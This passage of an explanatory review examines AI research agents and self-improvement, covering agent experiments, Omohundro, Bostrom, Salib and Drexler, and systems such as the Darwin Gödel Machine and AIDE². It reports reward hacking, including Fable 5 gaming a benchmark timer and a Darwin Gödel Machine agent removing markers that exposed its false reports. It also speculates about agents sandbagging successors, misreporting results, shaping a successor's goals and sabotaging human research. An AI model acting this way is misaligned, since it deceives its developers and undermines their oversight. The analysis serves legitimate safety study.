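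Fable 5 also spent effort exploiting the timer. Most of its apparent 22 per cent improvement disappeared when the researchers removed changes that only affected the measurement. For example, its program prepared data before the clock started and waited 60 seconds for the processor to cool. In several runs, Fable 5 turned to such tricks only after it had declared its work finished and the harness had prompted it to continue. Making an agent use its whole budget might remedy the early stopping seen in the Opus agents, but it can also lead the agent to look for flaws in the evaluator once it runs out of better ideas.

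### Finding a new method

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could reach a measurable goal that required a new idea. The agents had to find a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes, without ever having seen the paper that introduced it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the technique's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. This first version of the test covers only one technique, but the result suggests that a clear target is not enough when an agent cannot reach it by adjusting familiar methods.

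Another test gave agents even less guidance. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models worked on 25 machine-learning problems, with 12 hours and powerful processors. They had to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five fell short of the target.

Agents also tend towards familiar ideas when they work in large groups. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. The agents criticised one another's plans, repeated calculations and also published failed experiments. People chose the general research areas, but the agents often picked familiar topics or small variations on existing tests within them. Two AI judges compared 202 of the papers with similar human papers, without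 knowing which were which. They scored the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.0 out of 10, against 7.0) but lower for novelty (7.05, against 7.45). Both sets of scores may be unreliable, since the AI reviewers in the Kirgis study were more lenient than the human graders.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the speed can become infinite if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

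On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. The agents worked in groups whose members could message each other. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem in about 50 hours. That problem concerns the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction).

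That success made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising target. OpenAI moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. A group of about 10,000 agents guided this way found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

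The search was both broad and directed. The agents tried several problems and both possible answers, so no single agent's early choice could decide the outcome, as it did in the Kirgis study. Success on an easier problem then showed where to concentrate, and shared findings let each group build on the others' work. But people made several of the main decisions, including which problems to attempt and when to move the agents. OpenAI had also started after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, which gave it reason to think it might be able to solve one. The rumour later turned out to concern an Euler problem.

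The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Simon Willison, who writes about software, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI used a more capable internal model whose costs are unknown. At the Astra price, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million, more than 2,000 times the model budget of each agent in the Kirgis study.

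The evidence for the proof is strong but incomplete. The proof has a written version and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The written version is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two versions do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still expects the Lean version to be a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

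Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. The rules allow an outside force, but the version without one is a separate question. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed to have answered that question as well, but they had not yet released all the data needed to check their paper.

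It is also disputed how much the agents relied on their own ideas. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex of earlier work on related equations, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI denies this and says an internal investigation found that his prompts could not have influenced the system.

### Ability, training or instructions?

In these studies, agents usually tried many variations when tests took few resources and gave clear results. When they had to judge the value of a direction for themselves, they often settled on one too early. This pattern is rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol kept changing direction for too long, and two models never tried a promising idea on CIFAR-10 even though testing it would have taken few resources. An agent can also try many variations that are only small changes to the same few methods, as happened in the nanoGPT runs.

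Poor instructions don't seem to be the main cause. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration and later ignored them. After some trial runs, the researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, but it made sweeping changes based on single results and didn't solve the basic problems. By contrast, AIDE², a system that improves the harness of an automated experimenter, keeps only changes that score better on separate tests. The instructions may still have done some harm, because they required a paper and didn't let an agent report failure, which could have encouraged the detector agent to present its failures as a discovery.

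The harness may matter too. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the Kirgis study, points out that managing a budget and deciding when work is good enough depend on the harness as well as the model. In the one comparison of harnesses in Prime Intellect's results, Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's harness and 2,974 in another, but two runs in the same harness can differ by as much.

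Training is a plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model practice on problems that a program can check, and much less practice at deciding whether a line of research is worth continuing. It can also concentrate a model's attempts on its usual approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned from human writing, in which revising a paper takes days. The agents do not seem to recognise that they could revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. None of these studies tested either explanation by changing how a model was trained.

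Differences in ability clearly matter in the speedruns. Fable 5 retested old ideas and combined changes that looked bad separately, and it closed more than twice as much of the gap to the human record as Opus 4.8, the model in the main Kirgis experiments. Some habits of good research are therefore improving in newer models, at least when there is a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 on their open-ended questions because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents have become better at short research tasks, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

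A better test of the pattern would compare two groups of agents working on the same question with the same model, harness and budget. One group would receive a reliable score after each experiment, while the other would judge its own progress. If only the second group settled too early, the cause would be the lack of a good evaluator. If both did, a better evaluator alone would not fix the problem.

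## Whether a capable system would invest in improving itself

The agents in those studies worked on the questions people gave them, with the abilities they already had. A system that could divide its own time might first spend some of it getting better at the work. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how much work it has left to do.

### When an improvement pays for itself

Suppose a system has B hours for a job and can spend s of them making itself g times as fast. In the B − s hours that remain, it does as much as it would once have done in g(B − s) hours. The improvement therefore pays if

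g(B − s) > B,

which means that s must be less than B(1 − 1/g). With 1,000 hours and a 25 per cent speed-up (g = 1.25), the limit is 200 hours. If the attempt has only an even chance of success, and failure leaves the speed unchanged, the average speed is 1.125 times the original and the limit falls to about 111 hours. (As with Weitzman's boxes, the system pays before it knows what it will get.)

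An improvement that takes 100 hours to make can't save time overall on a single 40-hour task, however large the gain. But a system with a thousand such tasks ahead has 40,000 hours of work, so even a 1 per cent speed-up would justify spending up to 396 hours to achieve it.

Later improvements have less time to make up for the hours spent on them. Suppose the first 25 per cent speed-up takes 100 of the 1,000 hours, and each later one takes twice as much work as the one before. The second takes 160 hours, because the system now works faster, and is just worthwhile. The third would take 256 of the remaining 740 hours, well over the 148 at which it would break even. The system should therefore stop after two speed-ups, which raise its total output by about 16 per cent.

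The rule treats every improvement as a gain in speed, so it undervalues one that makes an impossible job possible. The size of g may also be limited, and experiments with systems that rewrite their own code measure it only for particular tasks. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how much self-modification can improve an agent's predictions. For example, rewriting its code gives an agent no new observations. After 100 flips of a coin about which it knows nothing else, even a perfect reasoner's estimate of the chance of heads is typically off by four or five percentage points.

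### Why almost any goal might call for it

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all AI systems would want to improve themselves once they were powerful enough, whatever their goals. "Want" only describes how such a system would behave, and does not imply feelings. The argument has four premises:

1. The system predicts the consequences of its actions and takes those that best serve its goals.
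2. Its possible actions include changing its own software or hardware.
3. Some of these changes would make it better at achieving its goals.
4. The gains last for the rest of its future, so they can be worth a great deal of effort.

If all four premises hold, the system will look for such changes and make them. The fourth premise matters most for the break-even rule. Omohundro writes that the changes "last forever", which makes B infinite, so any gain is worth any finite effort. A system that answers one request and then stops cannot benefit from the changes later, and a developer may replace even a long-running system within a year. The first premise can also fail, since a program may turn inputs into outputs without considering what happens afterwards.

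In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper, Omohundro warns that a change which subtly altered a system's goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. He therefore expects systems to study themselves in detail and make their goals explicit before modifying themselves. He doubts that people could prevent such modifications. If designers made a system averse to editing its own code, it might build another program to do the modified calculations, or add a new layer of software and edit that instead.

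The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Greater intelligence is one such goal, because better reasoning leads to better decisions.

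Bostrom allows more exceptions than Omohundro. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and acquiring that intelligence takes time, effort and storage. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

They also differ over how much irrationality an agent would remove. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could waste money travelling in circles. He expects a self-improving system to eliminate flaws like this before anyone exploits them, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom points out that an agent which doesn't expect to meet anyone able to exploit a flaw loses little by keeping it.

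Bostrom thinks the argument is strongest when an agent has fairly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, which might let it shape the whole future. Both B and g are then enormous. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a short version of the argument without these conditions: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

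An agent with a modest goal can still have a long horizon. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paper clips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. To rule this out, the task has to limit time and resources as well as the number of paper clips.

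### The system's own alignment problem

People have reason to fear an AI system more capable than themselves if they can't make sure that it shares their goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI system has the same reason to fear a more capable successor. He names one earlier writer, Joshua Gans, who reached a similar conclusion using economic models. But Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it could not align them. Salib tries to do without these assumptions.

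A system may find it hard to give its successor the same goal, because the goal a system learns can differ from the score used to train it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

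Suppose training rewards a system for making paper clips, and the system comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same scoring, and the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first system cares about bending metal, so by its standards the successor is a dangerous failure. The first system can't simply copy its goal into the successor, because what it learned is spread across billions of parameters that, according to Salib, nobody knows how to interpret.

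The break-even rule can include this risk. Let q be the probability that the successor shares its maker's goal, and suppose that otherwise it achieves nothing of value to the maker. The improvement is then worthwhile if q × g(B − s) is greater than B. If a 25 per cent speed-up takes 100 of 1,000 hours, the maker must be at least 89 per cent sure that its successor will share its goal. For a hundredfold speed-up that also takes 100 hours, 1.1 per cent is enough. If a successor with different goals would undo as much as one with the same goal would achieve, the figures rise to 94 per cent and just over 50 per cent.

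Salib's argument is therefore more convincing for modest gains than for enormous ones, unless larger changes are also much more likely to alter the system's goals. The calculation also depends on the system being able to carry on as before if it does nothing. If its developer is about to replace it, or a rival with other goals is about to overtake it, creating even an unreliable successor may be better than doing nothing.

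### Which improvements carry the risk

Salib considers retraining the clearest case, because training a new model and updating a system's own parameters can each produce new goals.

Instead of improving itself, a system could run more copies of itself, which would start with identical goals. Salib replies that training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. This could give it a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend", which would make every copy a competitor. He adds that large groups often act in ways that none of their members intended. Critics answer that the system could delete each copy after a short task and forbid it to make more copies. That would not be completely safe, but it might be safe enough for a system under pressure.

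Changes to the harness leave the model's learned goals in place and are made in ordinary code, which the system can read, test and reverse. This makes them less risky than retraining, but the harness holds the system's memory and instructions, and sometimes the evaluator that decides which changes to keep. A small mistake there can redirect the model's work, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine when an agent removed the markers that exposed its false reports.

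Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively limited and low-risk improvement. He suggests that a system might have to build a chip factory to get faster chips, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities. But a system could also move to existing faster chips, or rent more of them, and it isn't obvious why a modest increase in speed would change its goals.

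These safer improvements could add up. A system made several times faster by better hardware and a better harness could put the extra capacity into making sure that its next model shared its goals. Salib's argument is therefore a strong reason to delay retraining but a much weaker reason to avoid self-improvement altogether. People might not benefit if the system succeeded, because it could pass on goals that are bad for them. Some critics expect systems with simple, inhuman goals to pass them on more easily than systems with complicated human values, and so to be less cautious. It is unclear whether simple goals would be easier to recognise among the parameters.

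### Would progress stop at human level?

Salib predicts that progress will level off once AI systems are about as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way". He argues that most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody knows how to align a much more capable one. If AI systems gain these abilities in the same order, they will understand the danger of improving themselves before they can do it safely. Salib reasons that if alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, people would probably solve it soon too, which would also be good news.

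The prediction assumes that a system must understand its own goals before it can deliberately improve itself. Evolutionary coding systems such as AlphaEvolve make progress without this understanding. Salib accepts that people might use AI tools that have no awareness of their situation to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger. He leaves it out of his definition of self-improvement because he is answering an argument about rational agents. That is fair, but progress could continue even if every rational agent declined to take part.

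Cautious systems would also have to stop everyone else from improving AI. Salib suggests that they could coordinate better than people by showing one another their code, or because some of them are exact copies. They might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. But he concedes that reading another system's plans from its code may require solving a hard interpretation problem, of the same kind that stops a system from copying its own goals. The plan could also fail if a single company had one willing system.

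### Improvement as a service

Omohundro, Bostrom and Salib all consider a system that decides whether to change itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that rapid progress doesn't require such a system. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything, or one that alters itself, since a program that designs a better chip doesn't have to run on that chip.

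Automated research could accelerate itself, with no obvious limit. Drexler argues that building the whole process into one self-modifying agent would be harder and no more useful. He expects that advanced AI research could produce such agents, but he sees no natural role for them in doing that research.

He also separates learning from using what a system has learned. A translation system might know more than any person about history and chemistry and still only turn one text into another. Each job ends after a limited time, so stopping to improve itself would only slow the system down. The developer does have a reason to improve it, because if the service handles a million one-minute translations a day, a 1 per cent speed-up saves about 165 hours of computing daily. Each job also has a fixed budget, so the translator has no opportunity for the endless checking in Bostrom's example.

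Drexler doesn't think this removes the danger. He expects organisations that use such services to pursue power and resources eagerly, as Bostrom's thesis predicts for agents. He also accepts that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and that researchers need to study further the conditions under which services start to behave like agents.

The research agents of 2026 partly fit Drexler's description. In the speedruns, people chose the problem, and the agents improved the training of another model, not their own. But Drexler emphasised separate systems for separate tasks, whereas in the Kirgis study one general model carried out each project from start to finish. An agent that manages its own budget for six days is also much less limited than a translator.

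### What becomes of the system's motives

If people direct the research, progress doesn't depend on whether an AI system would choose to improve itself. A company makes that decision and can count every future use of the improved system as a benefit. An agent may then help to build a better model because that is its task. Omohundro's argument isn't needed to explain rapid improvement in this case, and the reluctance Salib describes would prevent it only if it were stronger than the agent's training to follow instructions.

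Motives could still affect how well the agent does the work. Salib's reasons for fearing a successor also apply to an agent told to build one. It might withhold its best ideas, or report that a promising method had failed. Developers would struggle to detect this from the results alone, because agents with no such motive already reject good ideas after one unlucky run.

An agent that expected its developer to build a successor anyway would have more to gain by influencing the successor's goals than by refusing to help. It could do this through the training data or tests it chose, while still delivering the more capable model the developer asked for. This incentive follows from Omohundro's claim that systems will try to preserve their goals, and it doesn't require the agent to want greater ability for itself.

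All of this assumes that the agent has goals beyond its current assignment. If it cares only about doing the present task well and within budget, it has no reason to sabotage its successor or shape its successor's values. Keeping an agent's goals that narrow may become harder as projects get longer, because an agent in charge of a year's research has to make choices for the sake of results many months away.

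## Systems that rewrite their own search procedure

Several AI systems already rewrite the code that controls their own search because their developers gave them that task. Such a system needs a way to propose changes to itself and a rule for deciding which to keep. A strict rule keeps out bad changes, but finding good ones depends on how the system proposes them.

### From heuristics to proofs

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for better heuristics. It stored these rules in the same form as the concepts it studied, so one rule could inspect and alter another. Each rule had a rating that rose when the rule contributed to something valuable, but one new rule earned a high rating by adding its name to the record of discoveries that other rules had made. Eurisko helped Lenat win a national tournament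 in a space-battle game two years running, with very unusual fleets. After its early successes, though, it found few useful new rules. Lenat concluded that it needed more knowledge about the world to find others, and moved on to building Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

Eurisko kept changes on weak evidence, whereas the design in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) requires a proof. One part of a Gödel machine acts in the world and another searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility it should maximise. It can replace any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that making the change now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.

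If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better change. So if its axioms are right, it never accepts a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be better. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life proves that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. By the break-even rule, the new hardware would have to be more than 11 per cent faster.

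At first, the machine searches for proofs almost blindly, using a form of Levin's search to look for a program that writes a suitable proof. If there are 64 possible instructions, a proof-writing program only 20 instructions long would slow the search by a factor of 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. The machine could later rewrite its proof searcher to be faster, but it would have to find the first proof with the original, slow search.

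The machine also has to ignore improvements it can't prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, and others have proofs that would take the machine too long to find. Systems built on language models face a more basic difficulty, because nobody can write axioms that predict how a model will respond to a new tool or prompt.

### Testing instead of proof

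In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system started with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and view or replace whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, suggested a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent then tried ten coding tasks, and more if it did well.

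Agents with high scores and few descendants had the best chance of becoming parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance. A new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored higher, at 38.0 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, while the starting agent did about equally well on those tasks and on the full set. The optimiser's curse probably explains some of the gap between the best agent's two Polyglot scores.

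Many of the changes were practical. The system learned to view files by line and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. It also added a form of best-of-n to itself, making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues tested two parts of the design by removing them. Without the archive, the system always modified its latest working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. A second variant kept the archive but had the original agent write every change. It improved at first but soon slowed down. The full system beat both variants on both benchmarks. The best SWE-bench agent's line of descent included two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56, so a rule that kept only improvements would have cut it off. These comparisons are hard to repeat because one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

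The system could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, but some later designs alter this part of the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by both its own score and its descendants' performance. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure that proposes their modifications.

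Zhang and colleagues also had to assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving itself. This assumption is plausible because the agent improves itself by changing its code, but choosing a good experiment takes more than programming skill.

### The two loops of AIDE²

AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026, tests agents on research tasks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the fullest experiment of this kind so far in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, though they are testing their own company's system.

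In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries changes, sees a public score for each and submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for contest puzzles and improving the harnesses of other agents. The agent's grade is its average hidden score.

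In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. If the new version gets a higher grade, it becomes the one to rewrite next. Every version has the same budget, so an agent can't raise its grade just by spending more.

In the main run, the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

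Seven acceptances are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because 100 equally good versions whose grades differed only by luck would still set about four new records on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100). The 0.075 rise in the grade is more convincing, since Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. The comparison with two years of engineering also overstates what AIDE² achieved, because it started from a pared-down version of an agent that people had already designed.

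The outer agent's search was directed, since the model proposed reasonable ideas from the literature, but most didn't help and only testing could show which did. Most of the rejected proposals that Srikanth and colleagues list resemble known methods, such as separate populations that occasionally exchange members, tournaments judged by a language model, and rules for when to restart. The tournaments lowered the grade by 0.09. At least five variants were meant to correct for the optimiser's curse when picking a solution, and none raised the grade.

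The hidden scores also mattered. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public scores, so a system that relied on those scores would have accepted them.

### The search policy it found

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. On one contest problem, nearly all its solutions descended from a single first draft. The final agent, produced by the 85th rewrite, divides its effort among five strategies, including cautious changes, aggressive rewrites and simple, robust solutions. Each solution is labelled with one strategy, and its descendants inherit that label.

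At each step the agent chooses a strategy and then works on the highest-scoring solution labelled with that strategy. It usually chooses with UCB1, a bandit rule that favours strategies with good average results or few tries. In 30 per cent of steps it chooses at random, weighted towards strategies that have produced the best single solutions. This partly offsets UCB1's reliance on averages.

Every five steps the agent also forks its best solution so far, continuing a copy under a different strategy. Suppose cautious changes have raised a score to 0.80 and then stopped helping. The greedy agent would keep making similar changes, and starting again would throw away the progress. Forking lets the agent try an aggressive rewrite of the 0.80 solution while keeping the original.

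The outer loop stayed greedy because its fixed rule was to rewrite the highest-graded agent so far. If a bad rewrite got the highest grade by luck, every later proposal would build on it until another agent beat that grade. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive gives some protection against this.

The improvement came partly from better choices and partly from shorter prompts. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the final agent used a short summary and added recent error messages only if at least 15 per cent of its solutions had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were about seven times shorter on one benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on three others. Shorter prompts cost less, so a budget set in dollars allows more tries.

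Another change repaired one task's hidden scoring program, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair may still have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher, and it shows that the agent's code could affect the evaluator. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of the changes account for the improvement.

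### Transfer to new tasks

To check that the agents had not just adapted to the selection tasks, Srikanth and colleagues tried them on four other benchmarks. ALE-Bench consists of programming contest problems, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of research projects. In WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any of the selection tasks.

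| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| After 47 rewrites | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| After 85 rewrites | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The improvement over the starting agent is clear on the first three benchmarks, but the comparison with the human-built agent is closer. The final agent leads the human-built agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences are about as large as chance would produce. On the weather task, both rewritten agents found the same kind of improvement in all three runs, while the other two agents came close in at most one. This result is impressive because the problem was unfamiliar, but it comes from a single task.

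Most of the gain came in the first half of the run. Between the 47th and 85th rewrites, only the ALE-Bench score rose noticeably.

A good harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final agent, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 in the starting agent. However, 48 of the starting agent's runs at this budget ended early because its prompts grew too long, so some of the difference may come from this one flaw.

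Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The agents wrote small programs for graphics processors and saw how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs and counted a program as reward hacking if it crashed or lost more than half of its apparent speed-up. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 39 per cent after 47 rewrites and 32 per cent after 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39 per cent.

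These rates come from 38 combinations of program and training run, so they amount to about 21 cases for the starting agent, 12 for the final one and 15 for the human-built one. The fall during the run is probably real, but the lead over the human-built agent could easily be chance. Nobody selected agents for honesty, but the hidden scores penalised solutions that did well only on the public scores, and the final agent's prompts remind the model that it will face a hidden test. Either could explain the fall.

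### Is the improved agent a better improver?

The human-built agent wrote every rewrite in the main run. The research agents got better, but none of them went on to improve the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments included a similar variant in which the original agent made every change, although Weco's outer agent was much more capable. If recursive self-improvement requires improved systems to carry out the next round of improvement, the main run did not achieve it.

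Srikanth and colleagues tested that step separately in their "ignition test". They started with the agent from the 47th rewrite and improved it further in six runs of 50 steps each. The outer agent was that same rewritten agent in three runs and the human-built agent in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 with the rewritten agent and 0.782 with the human-built one.

The rewritten agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40. This could mean the rewritten agent made improvements faster, but results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. A clear answer would take many more runs, which they say would cost too much.

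All these averages are also close to the main run's 0.778. Perhaps harness changes can't raise the grade much further with this model and these tasks. If so, even a better improver could have raised it only slightly more, and detecting its advantage would take harder tasks as well as more runs.

### Cheaper ways to direct the rewriting

AIDE² spends most of its budget on testing rewrites, because each new agent has to complete a full set of research tasks. Three other systems from autumn 2026 try to learn which changes help without running so many tests.

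In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) had an agent edit a copy of its own code after reading records of earlier editing sessions, including its failed commands. The edited agent then did the next round. The system never tested its changes on outside tasks. Two lines of agents ran side by side for ten generations, one told to develop new capabilities and the other to get better at changing its approach. Each could read the other's records and copy its tools.

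An agent that edits code runs into many of the problems it will meet on other coding tasks. In one case, a search tool cut out the middle of long lines of text, hiding what it had found. The other line of agents noticed from the records that the tool was faulty and repaired it. Across three benchmarks and two families of models, the two final agents' average score was always higher than the starting agent's. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where one agent rose from 43.8 to 55.1 per cent but the other reached only 44.9.

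With DeepSeek's models, the whole search cost $4.03, compared with about $8 for methods that tested each version on ten tasks. Its agents solved 96 of 110 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and the better of those methods solved 95. This suggests that testing on only ten tasks gives little guidance, but it doesn't suggest that a larger test would be worthless.

SelfSearch also gives some evidence on whether it helps to improve the agent that makes the edits. When the original agent made all the edits, the two final agents together succeeded in seven fewer of 240 SWE-bench Verified attempts with DeepSeek's models, and four fewer with OpenAI's. Both differences are in the same direction as the Darwin Gödel Machine results, but each is small enough to be due to chance.

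*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to a search procedure by replaying old searches. A short program, the exploration policy, decides which attempts to build on, how many to run at once and when to stop. Testing a new policy would normally take a whole new search. Dream-RSI instead saves every attempt and its score in a tree. When a candidate policy chooses a branch, the system looks up the stored result, so one search can test many policies. The policy with the best average over all the saved trees then runs the next real search.

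A replay contains only attempts that earlier policies made, so it can show that a policy would have reached the best known result sooner, but not that it would have found something better. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran new searches to compare Dream-RSI with the same starting policy left unchanged. On two tasks in speeding up programs for graphics processors, the unchanged policy needed 1.8 and 2.4 times as many attempts to reach similar results. On two others, Dream-RSI's programs ran 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast. Dream-RSI did better on one of three mathematical problems, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third. On a statistics task with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it made 317 attempts instead of 550 and produced a program that was faster on average but slower on five of the six data sets.

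The policy also learned when to search less. On one task, it cut attempts per round from 110 to 50 while progress was good and raised them again when progress stalled. Giving the model written advice based on earlier searches lowered the final result on that task.

In *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single agent revises its search procedure while the search is running. It could try up to 100 candidate programs on each of 21 tasks. After each batch, the agent studied the results and could change how it chose parent programs, instructed its helpers or stored what it had learned. On one contest problem, it found that large redesigns had succeeded only when they started from short programs. Its rule of keeping the highest scorers had been deleting those programs, so the agent began to save the best short one as well.

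The agent revised its search procedure between 2 and 22 times per task and judged the revisions by the results that followed. It withdrew at least one revision on 12 tasks. On one task, it introduced a bug that kept the five worst candidates instead of the best. It later found the bug and restored a deleted candidate, which became an ancestor of the winning program.

Organon beat three evolutionary systems on all ten contest problems, with an average score 20.5 per cent above the best of them, but did worse than some of them on packing circles and on one graphics-processor task. Ahmed and colleagues note that on 14 tasks at least 70 per cent of the improvement came after the agent's first revision. But that revision typically came after only four candidates, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point anyway. The limit on search also counted only candidates, not the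 computation the agent used to study its results and rewrite itself. Ahmed and colleagues agree that they still need repeated runs and tests of individual revisions. Organon starts afresh on each task, so there is no evidence yet that it can carry a better way of searching from one problem to the next.

### What a fixed model leaves untested

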